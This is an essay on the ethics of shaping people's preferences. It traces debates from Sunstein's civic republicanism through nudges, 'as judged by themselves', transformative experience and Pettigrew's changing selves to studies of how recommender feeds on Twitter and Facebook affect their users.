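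Mashaw was less alarmed by this than he expected other lawyers to be, since he thought judges always need some view of what a legislature is for. He complained that Sunstein's view settled very little. A strong theory would decide hard cases, and a weaker one would at least narrow the acceptable answers. Sunstein's only affected the terms in which judges discuss a case. Mashaw knew of no theory of interpretation that did more, but he thought Sunstein needed one because critics on the left and right were saying that interest groups seize state power for themselves. A vague appeal to the public good would not answer those critics, and it might even give the groups better language for what they were doing.

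An official who shapes preferences can treat citizens as Mashaw's judge treats the legislature, by asking what they would want if they had deliberated properly. Because the citizens haven't done so, she has to supply the answer herself, and they may not recognise it as theirs.

### Officials who guess wrong

Even an official with an excellent reason for a policy may misjudge its effects. John Ferejohn, in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, called this worry Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted attempts to rebuild society from a theory. The Burkean agrees with Sunstein that institutions form preferences. But she thinks it is hard to know how a given law will affect them, and she doubts that politicians would choose wisely if they did know. She is also reluctant to let a body with coercive powers try to shape preferences.

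Sunstein favoured giving members of the public a right to airtime, which he expected to improve public discussion. Bennett's remarks on broadcasting show how it could make discussion worse. Bennett thought such a right would discourage controversial programmes, a complaint that had also helped to end the fairness doctrine, and would take time and some editorial control away from stations. Listeners can absorb only so much, so more voices may leave them understanding less.

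Ferejohn did not accept that such doubts favour leaving preferences to the market. They are doubts about prediction, and the effects of social and economic processes are also hard to predict. When advertisers began to pay for television, nobody could have predicted how decades of it would affect children's tastes. Defending either intervention or abstention requires a theory that predicts the results of each, and without one the Burkean has no more reason to trust the advertisers than the ministry.

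He was right about knowledge, but the Burkean's worry about coercion applies more to government than to broadcasters. A viewer can switch off a station she dislikes, but she has to pay a tax even if she objects to it. A national regulator can make one mistake everywhere at once, whereas competing firms may make different mistakes and lose customers as a result. The contrast is weaker where a few licensed stations all depend on the same advertisers.

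Bennett's point about long acceptance supports anything old, whoever created it, and not just the market. The fairness doctrine was thirty-eight years old when the Federal Communications Commission abandoned it, so a consistent Burkean might well have defended it.

Sunstein's usual reply was that law always allocates rights to someone, so officials influence preferences whether they mean to or not. That is true, but it doesn't show that officials can produce the preferences they intend. His preference for mild measures, such as information and subsidies, was a better answer, because a government can withdraw them if they fail. But people may keep a taste they acquired under a subsidy for life, even after the subsidy ends.

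A subjective welfarist seems to have a more basic objection than the Burkean. She believes that people's preferences are already formed and that a government gets its authority only from their agreement, so trying to shape those preferences looks both futile and improper. Ferejohn argued that even she need not oppose all intervention, depending on what she means by a preference. Suppose a viewer ranks whole ways of life, and her first choice is a life in which she enjoys documentaries. A scheme that led her to enjoy them would satisfy a preference she already has, and she could agree to it in advance.

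If the welfarist counts only tastes for particular things, she may permit far too much. Her theory gives her no view about which tastes people should have, so she might favour those that take the fewest resources to satisfy. A government could then succeed by teaching its citizens to want less. To avoid this, she has to give special weight to what people wanted before anyone changed their tastes, and she has to ask them to find that out.

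### Who takes part in the discussion

Sunstein relied on public discussion to show which changes citizens really endorse. Michael Fitts, in *Look Before You Leap*, a 1988 reply to *Beyond the Republican Revival*, warned that people would not take part in such a discussion as equals. He took his motto from Paul Starr's history of American medicine: "The dream of reason did not take power into account." Fitts was writing about legislatures and did not discuss tastes in television, but if better-organised groups dominate the discussion, the aspirations it produces will be largely theirs.

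Sunstein wanted to protect representatives from pressure by their constituents, to have courts check that lawmakers had actually deliberated, and to use proportional representation so that more groups took part. Fitts argued that these reforms would spread power among many independent people. When a measure needs the consent of many, each can delay it, and the status quo survives by default. A narrow group that gains some of this power can trade it for favours. Ordinary voters lose track of who is responsible for what, though lobbyists probably do not. And when politics becomes a debate about principles, people with more education and money can follow and join it more easily. Fitts thought the poor would do better with strong political parties, which gather scattered voters into a majority and use deals and patronage to get things done.

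Fitts cited the recent history of Congress as evidence. Over the previous thirty years, its members had become more independent of their party leaders. More groups had gained representation and members argued more about ideology, as civic republicans would have hoped. But Congress had also become worse at coordinated action and narrow interests had gained influence, which tended to produce deficits and laws with inconsistent aims. This evidence is suggestive at most, because much else changed in those decades. American parties have since become much more disciplined, yet stalemate in Congress has persisted, so weak parties can't have been the whole cause. Fitts's point about education is harder to dismiss, and Elster had made a similar one about who takes part in politics.

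In *The Republican Revival and Racial Politics* (1988), from the same symposium, Derrick Bell and Preeta Bansal doubted that black Americans should trust in a shared common good, given how often the community that defined it had excluded them. Sunstein recognized such exclusion and wanted courts to look closely at laws that affect groups facing pervasive prejudice, because a legislature is unlikely to give those groups a fair hearing.

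Bennett thought this remedy was circular. Usually the best evidence that a group did not get a fair hearing is that it got an unfair law. Judges must therefore decide what a fair law would have been, and they can't rely on an agreement among equal citizens, because the case is before them for lack of one. This is a good objection to Sunstein's claim that agreement is the only test, but it is less damaging to the practice. A judge who sees that a state has kept black citizens from voting does not need a complete theory of fairness to distrust the laws it passes about them.

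Later theorists have kept returning to this circle, including Paul Gowder in *Reconstituting We the People*. He describes it as a general problem for constitutions, because law needs democracy to justify it, but only law can settle who belongs to the people that decides. Drawing on Frederick Douglass and Jürgen Habermas, he argues that civic republicans can solve the problem where political inclusion is genuine and equal. That condition is demanding, and it had not been met for the groups Bell and Bansal had in mind.

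People outside the discussion may also be the ones whose preferences it changes most. Bennett observed that legislatures routinely decide for children, prisoners and non-citizens, who have no seats in them. A rule requiring stations to carry educational programmes is meant to influence children's tastes, though no child votes on it. Most people accept this because children need somebody to choose for them, but adults who are missing from the discussion have given nobody that role.

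### Whether adaptation discredits a preference

Calling someone's preference adaptive can exclude her in a less obvious way, by giving officials a reason to discount what she tells them. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), the philosopher Dale Dorsey argued that adaptation has no bearing on how much a preference matters. Some adaptive preferences deserve little weight, but in his view never because they are adaptive.

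The worker who persuades herself that her solvent is harmless has a preference that rests on a false belief. That preference would be just as poor a guide to her good if a careless doctor had given her the belief. In other cases the problem is fear, or that what the person has come to accept is bad. Without such defects, there seems to be nothing wrong with adaptation. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted her wants to her options as much as the fox did, but hardly anyone would say that her love of teaching doesn't count.

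Elster had a possible answer. He thought that learning to want what you can have threatens autonomy when it happens without your noticing, but not when you do it deliberately. But the pianist may never have decided to love teaching. It may have grown on her over several years, as people grow fond of the town where they live. If unnoticed origins were enough to discredit a preference, nearly all preferences would be discredited.

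The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes showed in 2009 how easily observers can misuse the idea. Many disabled people say they are content with their lives. An observer who calls this contentment adaptive has usually already assumed that disability is bad for them. Calling it adaptive then gives him a reason to ignore the people whose testimony might correct him.

Sunstein could reply that he never relied on adaptation alone, since his second class also requires undue limitations or unjust conditions. The reply is good, but it concedes most of Dorsey's point, because his argument now rests on the injustice. A profession that bars women wrongs the women who still want to enter it as much as those who have stopped thinking about it.

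Adaptation still matters, though less, as a reason to be cautious about evidence of what people want. If people in a smoggy town say they would pay little for clean air, a government has a reason to clean the air for a while and then ask them again.

Other philosophers have tried to defend the category by narrowing it. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader limited it to preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing and that formed in conditions hostile to it. She also wanted outsiders to work out with the people concerned whether a preference qualifies. Her definition avoids condemning the pianist, but it requires an account of flourishing, and Pangle would still ask whose account it is.

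### Four questions for anyone who shapes preferences

The critics raise four questions about a legislature, school or company that changes what people want. Whose preferences does it change? Who decides how to change them? What authorises them to decide? And what checks them if they choose badly or abuse their power?

Ferejohn's doubts apply to markets as well as governments, so the questions apply to both. For example, a law that requires stations to carry educational programmes in the afternoon is meant to change children's tastes. Officials and producers choose the direction of that change, and their authority comes from adults' votes. Elections and courts can check them, although voters may not know whom to blame and judges may have no agreed standard to apply.

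Without the law, a station might fill the same hours with cartoons to sell breakfast cereal, and these would influence the same children. Schedulers and advertisers would choose the direction of that influence, and their authority would consist of a broadcasting licence and whatever parents permit by leaving the set on. Parents can switch it off, and the station will notice if enough of them do. But if the cartoons make children want more cartoons, the audience figures will rise, and the station will take that as a sign that it is doing well.

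## From public discussion to the chooser's own judgment (2000–2019)

In the early 1990s Sunstein hoped that public discussion would show which tastes citizens stood by, so that the law would not have to rely on audience figures. By 2008, when he published *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, his test was whether the people affected thought they were better off. He never gave up on deliberation, but in the years between he had found reasons to doubt that discussion always improves people's opinions.

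### Fifteen minutes in Colorado

In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), Sunstein drew lawyers' attention to group polarization. People who lean the same way on a question tend to lean further that way after discussing it together. In a well-known French experiment, which Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published in 1969, students who already liked President de Gaulle and distrusted Americans did both more strongly after talking to one another.

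Part of the explanation is that a like-minded group hears mostly arguments for the view it already holds. Suppose six people favour spending more public money on television, and each has thought of two arguments for it and one against, all of them different. If they share everything they know, each will have twelve arguments for and six against, so her surplus of arguments in favour grows from one to six. Nobody has lied or given in to pressure, and each may be responding sensibly to what she has heard. Views also shift for less respectable reasons. Someone who finds that she is less enthusiastic than the rest of the group may shift her view to keep up, and hesitant people grow more confident simply because others agree with them.

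David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested for the effect among ordinary citizens in 2005 and reported the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). The title refers to Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin's proposal for a national holiday on which voters would meet to discuss politics. The researchers divided 63 people into ten groups, five in Boulder, a liberal city, and five in Colorado Springs, a conservative one. They screened out people who did not fit their city's reputation. Participants first recorded privately, on a ten-point scale, how far they agreed with three proposals: that the United States should sign a treaty to combat global warming, that employers should give preference to members of disadvantaged groups, and that states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then discussed each proposal for about fifteen minutes and tried to agree on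 an answer. Afterwards, participants privately rated the proposals again.

The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions, and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. On the climate treaty, Colorado Springs participants moved from close to neutral on average to clearly opposed, while Boulder's strong support grew stronger. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. The final answers were private, so participants were probably not just agreeing out of politeness.

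People who move to a more extreme view may be moving toward the correct one. But Boulder already supported the treaty more than Colorado Springs did, and the two cities moved further apart, so at least one of them moved away from the right answer, wherever it lies on the scale.

This weakens one reason for giving a citizen's vote more weight than her viewing habits, namely that argument has tested her vote. If each city had spent an afternoon discussing public television, the resulting aspirations would have depended heavily on who was in the room. The experiment is limited as evidence about politics in general, because the groups were small, the discussions were short, and the researchers chose participants who would mostly agree. It shows what happens when people talk to their own side, which many people do most of the time.

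### Better conditions for discussion

Sunstein drew a broader lesson from laboratory research in *Infotopia* (2006), writing that the findings were an extremely serious problem for people who favour deliberation as a way of improving judgments. The political philosopher David Estlund replied in *On Sunstein's Infotopia* (2009) that Sunstein's own descriptions of the studies pointed to the opposite conclusion. Estlund did not discuss the Colorado experiment. He relied mostly on Sunstein's accounts of the studies and did not check them against the originals, so his complaint is about what Sunstein inferred from them.

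Estlund questioned how Sunstein evaluated deliberation. Whether a group should talk before deciding depends on how its decision after talking compares with the one it would have reached without talking, but Sunstein often compared the group's decision with its best member's answer. In one study of brainteasers, groups that talked did better than their average member but worse than their best one, and Sunstein counted this against deliberation. However, a group seldom knows in advance who its best member is, so it can't just adopt that member's answer.

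In another study, groups tended to move towards the majority's view even when the majority was wrong, though they did so more often when it was right. The groups were correct 66% of the time and individuals 62% of the time. Sunstein described the groups as only slightly better, while Estlund called the margin significant. Groups did much better in a game of economic strategy and in an exercise in which players set interest rates to steer an economy. Talking made no difference when people guessed how many beans were in a jar. Estlund did not find this surprising, because the average guess is often very accurate already and people have little useful information to share about the number of beans.

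Estlund was right about the comparison, and most of the studies he reviewed favour discussion. But they all concern tasks on which an experimenter can score the results, and nobody can score a preference for documentaries. The studies support the claim that discussion can correct the beliefs on which a preference rests, such as a mistaken idea of what public television costs.

Another of Estlund's points applies more directly to Colorado. He distinguished meetings, in which people talk to those present, from broadcasts, such as speeches and essays, which anyone may come across. A large country deliberates through both, and most of its citizens are absent from any one meeting. People in Boulder can read what people in Colorado Springs write. A fault in small meetings may therefore be harmless in the country as a whole, as long as people don't also read only those who agree with them. Sunstein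 had already worried in *Republic.com* (2001) that the internet would make such selective reading easy.

The political scientist James Fishkin has tried to improve the meeting itself. In the deliberative polls he first described in 1988, organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to meet. They give the participants balanced briefing materials, which they also publish. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and question experts and politicians with opposing views. They then answer the original questions again in private, without having to reach agreement.

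Between 1996 and 1998, Fishkin ran eight such polls for electric utilities in Texas. The share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four in five, and the results helped persuade the state to require more renewable power. In 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought together 526 people from around the United States to discuss issues that sharply divided the parties. The participants generally moved towards the centre, and the effect lasted for at least a year. The organisers had put the same questions to a control group that did not attend, which makes it less likely that the shift reflected a nationwide change in opinion.

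The contrast with the Colorado results suggests that the conditions of a discussion matter a great deal. It doesn't show which conditions matter most, because a deliberative poll changes the mix of people, the information, the moderation and the amount of time all at once. Someone also has to set those conditions. In Texas, the organisers had to decide which facts about wind power to include in the briefing and which experts represented the other side. Publishing the materials at least lets critics check those decisions.

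Most citizens never take part in a deliberative poll. Fishkin claims that the poll shows what the public would probably conclude if everyone had the same opportunity to deliberate. This is better evidence than Mashaw's judge had, because real people deliberated, whereas she only imagined a legislature doing so. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a vote open to everyone has more legitimacy than the conclusions of a randomly chosen few. A viewer who stayed at home might reasonably say that she has not changed her mind, whatever the 526 participants concluded after a long weekend of discussion.

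### Asking the person concerned

Thaler and Sunstein's test lets that viewer decide. They wrote in *Nudge* that they aimed to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) explains in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the goal is people's welfare, and that their own judgments are good but imperfect evidence of whether a nudge has increased it. The test is therefore about benefit and doesn't settle who has the right to nudge. *Nudge* keeps a smaller role for public reasons. Borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, Thaler and Sunstein said that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unwilling to defend in public.

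In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, the economist Robert Sugden (2016) accused Thaler and Sunstein of using "as judged by themselves" in two senses. In one, the phrase refers to what a person would choose with complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control, which economists call her latent preferences. On this reading, a nudge can serve someone's own judgment even if she has never made that judgment. In Sugden's example, a man named Bill eats a high-fat diet for years and thinks throughout that he is eating sensibly. Experts think he is making a mistake, and the judgment they attribute to him is their own.

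Sugden also doubted that latent preferences exist. To find them, an economist has to identify a person's errors and remove their effects from her choices. He noticed that Thaler and Sunstein, in discussing obesity, start from the medical evidence that it is bad for people and infer that many obese people must be choosing badly, without identifying any particular error in their reasoning. Even after the errors are removed, there may be no stable preference left. A perfectly rational customer in a hurry might take whichever dish is nearest, because choosing carefully isn't worth her time.

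In the other sense, people do make the judgment but fail to act on it. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashew nuts before dinner because his guests were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden accepted that the guests wanted this nudge, but thought such cases were much rarer than Thaler and Sunstein's argument required. He suggested that most people who ignore dietary advice do not see themselves as struggling with temptation.

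Sunstein answered that the test works well in many cases. In his examples, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, so his doctor texts him reminders. Edna has always meant to join her university's pension plan, and the university now enrols her unless she opts out. Neither needs to acquire a new preference to be glad of the help. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satellite navigation device, which plans a route to the destination the driver has chosen. He thinks the test also works for people with self-control problems, such as Ted, who wishes he had never started smoking and quits after seeing graphic pictures on the packets.

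Sunstein tried to show that self-control problems are common by asking about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small. Seventy per cent said they did. In his reply, Sugden objected that almost anyone could say yes to so broad a question. Sunstein had also introduced the question by remarking that many people believe they have such an issue, which is a well-known kind of nudge. Sugden proposed looking instead at how many people use devices that restrain them. He cited a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, where about 3,000 accounts a week were being locked with a "panic button". That is roughly one customer in 900 each week, although the figure leaves out gamblers who would like to stop but can't bring themselves to use the button.

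Sunstein and Sugden also disagreed about what opinion polls show. Surveys in the United States, Australia and several European countries have found large majorities in favour of nudges towards healthier living. Sunstein took this as strong evidence that people want to be nudged. Sugden replied that they may think nudges are good for other people and accept being nudged themselves as a minor drawback. This is the old distinction between what people want as citizens and what they want as consumers. In 1991 Sunstein could have said that the citizen's view should often prevail. But if the test is each person's judgment of her own welfare, her opinion of what would help other people is irrelevant.

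### Mary and Thomas

Sunstein himself supplied the most troublesome cases. Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap but covers less. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world, her employer enrols her in a Gold plan, which costs more but covers more, and she likes that plan and doesn't want to switch either. Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have a risky operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose by refusing, and he agrees. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against it, stressing what he could lose by going ahead, and he agrees with that too.

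If an employer asks Mary which plan she prefers before enrolling her, she will have no answer, because she has no preference. If the employer asks afterwards, she will approve of whichever plan she has, Bronze or Gold. Either plan would pass the test, because the employer's choice produces the judgment that is supposed to assess it. Sunstein accepts this and concludes that some direct inquiry into what is good for people is unavoidable in such cases.

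Sugden thought that Sunstein had still oversimplified the case by assuming that the nudge changes Thomas's preference and that Thomas is content afterwards. On Sugden's view, Thomas has one set of preferences that depend on how he is looking at the matter. If, shortly before the operation, he reads a medical website that emphasizes the risks, he may wish he had refused. His judgment of what would make him better off varies with the context, so a doctor can't use it to decide which context to put him in.

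A study by Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) is close to a real version of Thomas's case. They gave seriously ill patients a form on which to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life, which could mean a ventilator or a feeding tube. The researchers had already ticked comfort on some forms, longer life on others, and nothing on the rest. Patients could change the tick. When comfort was already ticked, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 66% when nothing was ticked and 43% when longer life was ticked. The researchers then told the patients what they had done, explained how a ticked box can affect a choice, and invited them to choose again. Only two of the 132 patients changed their answers.

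The choices were thus more stable than Sugden's story about the website suggests, although telling someone about a ticked box is a weaker challenge than arguing forcefully for the opposite choice. This stability doesn't help the test. The tick seems to have determined the choice for about a third of the patients, since the two extreme groups differ by 34 percentage points, and nearly all of them stood by the result. A hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from their approval about which box to tick.

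Sunstein suggests that officials might look at what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. In Halpern's study, two thirds of the patients whose forms had no box ticked in advance chose comfort, so a hospital might tick that box for everyone. This is a sensible way to set a default when one is needed, and less arbitrary than following the hospital's own preference. But it relies on other patients' judgments, and Thomas could be among the third who would have chosen the other way. Neither he nor the hospital can tell whether he is.

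Sunstein argues that the test is still useful because it restricts what officials may do. He imagines Gretchen, who happily eats high-calorie lunches until her employer makes the salads more prominent. She then eats salad and enjoys it just as much. If she had hated the salad, the new layout would have failed the test. So would a default health plan that Mary resented as soon as she needed a doctor. The test constrains careless or self-serving nudges, since people often notice when a default costs them money or a meal tastes bad.

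But the constraint weakens as the influence on people's judgment grows stronger. A nudge that leaves Gretchen's tastes alone has to satisfy them, but one that could make her like anything would always pass. Sunstein sees the danger and recalls the last lines of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which Winston Smith, broken by torture, loves Big Brother. He replies only that whether people approve afterwards is still highly relevant to their subjective welfare. That may be so, but Winston's approval seems to be no defence of how his captors obtained it.

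Sunstein also describes Jonathan, who likes to talk on his phone while driving. After seeing some vivid warnings, he stops and can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings changed his preference, so his approval is partly their product, just as Mary's is the product of her employer's default. But Jonathan can explain his approval by saying that phoning while driving is dangerous, which would be true even if he had never seen the warnings, whereas Mary can say only that she likes her plan. A person's approval after an intervention is better evidence when she can support it with reasons that don't depend on the intervention. Sunstein's test, as he states it, doesn't require such reasons, although public discussion at its best does.

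### Experiences that change the judge

Some choices change the chooser far more than choosing a health plan or a lunch does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* applies the term to experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences or her goals in life. Falling in love for the first time is one example, and having a child is the most discussed. The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the idea in a 2014 book.

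Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that the test used for nudges has no single answer for such choices, because people may be happy whichever way they decide. Suppose a government wants to know whether encouraging a young couple to have a child would be good for them. If they have one, they may well say they can't imagine life without their child, and if they don't, they may be equally glad of their freedom. In both cases, the decision will have helped to form the values they judge it by.

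Parenthood is harder than Thomas's case. A doctor can at least try to show Thomas both sides of the figures, but nobody can fully inform the couple, since part of what they need to know is what being a parent would be like for them. They can ask parents, but parents judge the choice by the values that parenthood gave them. Paul and Sunstein think comparing the welfare of the two lives directly might settle some cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the goods in such different lives can be measured on the same scale.

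The viewer who watches comedies faces a milder version of this problem, because she can watch a documentary tonight and get a fair idea of what it is like. But a couple usually know that they are making a large decision, whereas her taste may change so gradually that she already has the new taste by the time the change is worth asking her about.

Because she wishes she preferred documentaries, she will approve both before and after if the service steers her towards them, but only after if it steers her towards comedies. The test therefore favours documentaries in her case, much as it favours the pictures that help Ted to stop smoking. Another viewer with the same habits but no such wish would be in Mary's position, and the test would favour neither. The two viewers' logs might be identical, so a service applying the test would have to ask them about their wishes.

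### Giving each self a vote

Even the first viewer might wonder why her present wish should decide the matter, when her future self will have different tastes and have to live with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asked which values a person should use when she knows that her values will change. He proposed treating her as a group of past, present and future selves, and combining their views. In a project description for the University of Bristol, he compares this to combining several climate scientists' estimates into one forecast of sea level. Those estimates are usually combined by taking a weighted average, and he uses the same method for selves.

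Pettigrew holds that future selves must have some weight in a decision because it affects them. He is more tentative about past selves. In a post for Cardiff University, he suggests that if past selves made sacrifices to put the present self where she is, she may owe it to them to consider their values. Someone who trained for ten years as a pianist may owe something to the younger self who practised every night, even if she now cares less about music.

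The viewer's case can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose she loved documentaries as a student, and her past self would rate a life with documentaries at 8 out of 10 and one with comedies at 4. Her present self, who only mildly wants to change, rates them 6 and 5. Her future self will have adapted to whichever life she gets and will rate it at 9. If each self has equal weight, documentaries average about 7.7 and comedies 6. The future self adds the same amount to both options, so the past and present selves' ratings determine which one scores higher. Pettigrew's method can therefore produce an answer where approval after the fact does not.

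But the answer depends on the weights. Suppose documentaries would leave her a little gloomy, and her future self would rate that life at 7 instead of 9. With equal weights, documentaries still score higher, by 7 to 6. If the future self counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, comedies score higher, by 8.1 to 7. Pettigrew devotes much of his book to how a person should set these weights. Any average also assumes that a 9 from a contented future self means the same as a 9 from the student, and Paul and Sunstein question whether there is such a common scale.

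Pettigrew's theory is about how a person should decide for herself, and it becomes more troubling if somebody else does the calculation. The viewer may reasonably give her student self a lot of weight or hardly any. If a video service chose the weights, it would be deciding which version of her matters most, and it would have a motive to favour her future self, whose tastes it can influence. It could ask for her present ratings, and perhaps for her memory of past ones, but her future ratings would depend partly on what it did next. The more it could make her enjoy whatever it planned to show, the higher the average for that plan would be. Researchers who model recommenders mathematically have met the same problem.

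## What recommender feeds do to their users (2001–2026)

In his 2001 book *Republic.com*, Sunstein extended his argument from broadcasting to the internet. Websites had begun to let people pick the topics of their own newscasts, and the TiVo television recorder learned its owner's tastes and suggested programmes to match. Nicholas Negroponte, a technologist at MIT, had called the end point of this trend the "Daily Me", a package of news and entertainment containing only what its reader chose in advance. Sunstein thought a perfect Daily Me would be bad for democracy even if every reader loved it.

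Sunstein's *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) describes a reader of *Time* magazine who comes across an article on endangered species in Madagascar. She would never have asked for it, but it might interest her and even affect what she does. Newspapers, evening bulletins and busy streets regularly produce such encounters, which may change people's interests and views. A reader who sees only what she has already chosen probably gets few chances to want anything else, so her next choices are likely to resemble her last ones. A filter that serves her preferences therefore also helps to form them, just as years of light television helped to form viewers' tastes.

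He suggested mild remedies: political websites could link to their opponents, popular sites could link to serious discussion of public issues, and the government could perhaps subsidise such discussion. He preferred voluntary action and was not sure that any response would be worthwhile.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed Sunstein's book in *Information Cocoons* and thought it was alarmist. He guessed that most people are curious, don't want to plan everything they see, and like to know what everyone else knows. He also objected on principle, arguing that the freedom to read and hear what one wants is part of a person's sovereignty over herself, and that the collective has no right to control it.

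By the time Sunstein (2017) returned to the subject in *#Republic*, companies such as Facebook and Google were building a Daily Me for readers, who no longer had to build their own. He conceded that many people dislike echo chambers and that most browsing takes place on mainstream sites. He described his central claims as "not empirical", because they concerned the kind of culture that suits a democracy.

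Nagel's objection is weaker now that companies, rather than readers, do the filtering. A reader who asks for basketball news is using the freedom he defends, but she hasn't asked for it if her feed fills with basketball because she once paused over a clip. The company can still appeal to her freedom, but only if her clicks and pauses show what she wants.

### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love crisps, or he may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away even as he reaches for another. The host can't tell which from how much he has eaten. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

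Their model treats a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. She watches a series of videos. After each, there is a probability p that the impulsive self is hooked, in which case she goes straight on to the next video without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and the chance that it still wants more after any given video is q. Each video also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. If she visits at all, the expected number of videos she watches, T, and her expected benefit, S, are

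T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both equations, the first term covers the videos she wants and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough.

Suppose a video is worth 2 to her, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.9, so that she wants ten videos on average. If nothing hooks her impulsive self, she watches ten and gains 10. Now the company finds videos that are no better but much harder to stop watching, and p rises to 0.9. She watches nineteen and gains only 1, because the last nine give her nothing and take time worth 9. If the company instead found videos so good that she wanted nineteen, she would gain 19. The average session is nineteen videos long in both cases, so the company can't tell from session length whether it has helped her. In the first case, if p rises slightly further, to about 0.91, she no longer gains from visiting and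 quits, although her use had been growing until then.

In the model, the company wants its users to be happy but fails because it infers their preferences from their behaviour, so changing its motives would not be enough. Videos that are hard to stop watching may also be better, in which case engagement and benefit to users can rise together for a while before diverging.

This theory offers no data and assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which Franklin and colleagues warned against taking for granted. It also treats a user's tastes as fixed, unaffected by what she watches. Yet Kanwal and Tran report that psychologists have found people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their earlier preference was weak or uncertain. When a feed wrongly predicts what a user wants, her choices from it may therefore partly create the wants it predicted.

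### Asking users about their tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

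Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets picked by Twitter's ranking to those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small.) But they liked the ranked set's political tweets less, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time on the service when it ranks their tweets. Engagement was thus of some use as a guide to what people wanted, but it was misleading about politics.

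One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. The selected tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, but the feed was more one-sided. Most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own party, while attacks on the other party remained about as common. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, the simulation may have had few civil ones from the other side to promote. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

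In *Republic.com 2.0*, his 2007 revision of *Republic.com*, Sunstein wanted to judge communications technology by its effect on people as citizens, according to a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review. A feed that merely matched what each user told a survey would not have satisfied him. The audit measured users' stated preferences and passing feelings at a single moment, so it could not show whether the feed changed them. To find that out, researchers have to change the feed and see what happens.

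### Experiments on Facebook

In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as evidence of emotional contagion. The company randomly withheld some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group of users, and some that contained negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words and more positive ones.

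The effect was tiny, and the researchers could detect it only because the sample was so large. They measured the words people typed and inferred emotion from them, but a user whose friends seem gloomy may tone down her holiday news out of tact without feeling any different.

The study is better known for the dispute over consent. The researchers argued that users had agreed to such research by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Critics replied that nobody reads such a policy as permission to experiment on their mood. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the paper, later expressed concern that the company's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment by pointing out that Facebook constantly imposes ranking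 changes on everyone, usually without learning how they affect people. It seems odd to object only when the company randomises a change and measures the result.

Meyer's point is good, but it can also count against the ordinary changes. If Facebook needs permission to make some users' feeds gloomier for a week, it is unclear why it would not need permission to do so for years as a side effect of selling advertisements. Participants in the later trials described here agreed to take part, so those trials provide evidence about the effects of feeds without raising the same problem.

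Before the American midterm elections of 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks. About three in five would accept less than $102. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of these users to deactivate and compared them with the rest. Deactivating freed about an hour a day. Those who deactivated knew less about the news (by 0.19 standard deviations), had less polarised political opinions (by 0.16), and reported slightly greater well-being (by 0.09).

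This trial measured behaviour, beliefs and attitudes, and came unusually close to measuring a preference. After the four weeks, the people who had left Facebook used it less than the others did and wanted less money to give it up again. Using Facebook thus seems to sustain the desire to use it, which would make that desire partly endogenous. But people may instead have learned that they missed Facebook less than they had expected, which would be a change in belief rather than in underlying taste. The design can't separate these explanations. It also can't isolate the effect of the ranking, because people who deactivate their accounts also lose their friends' messages, their groups and the advertisements. And it leaves out the people most attached to Facebook, who would have wanted more than $102 to leave.

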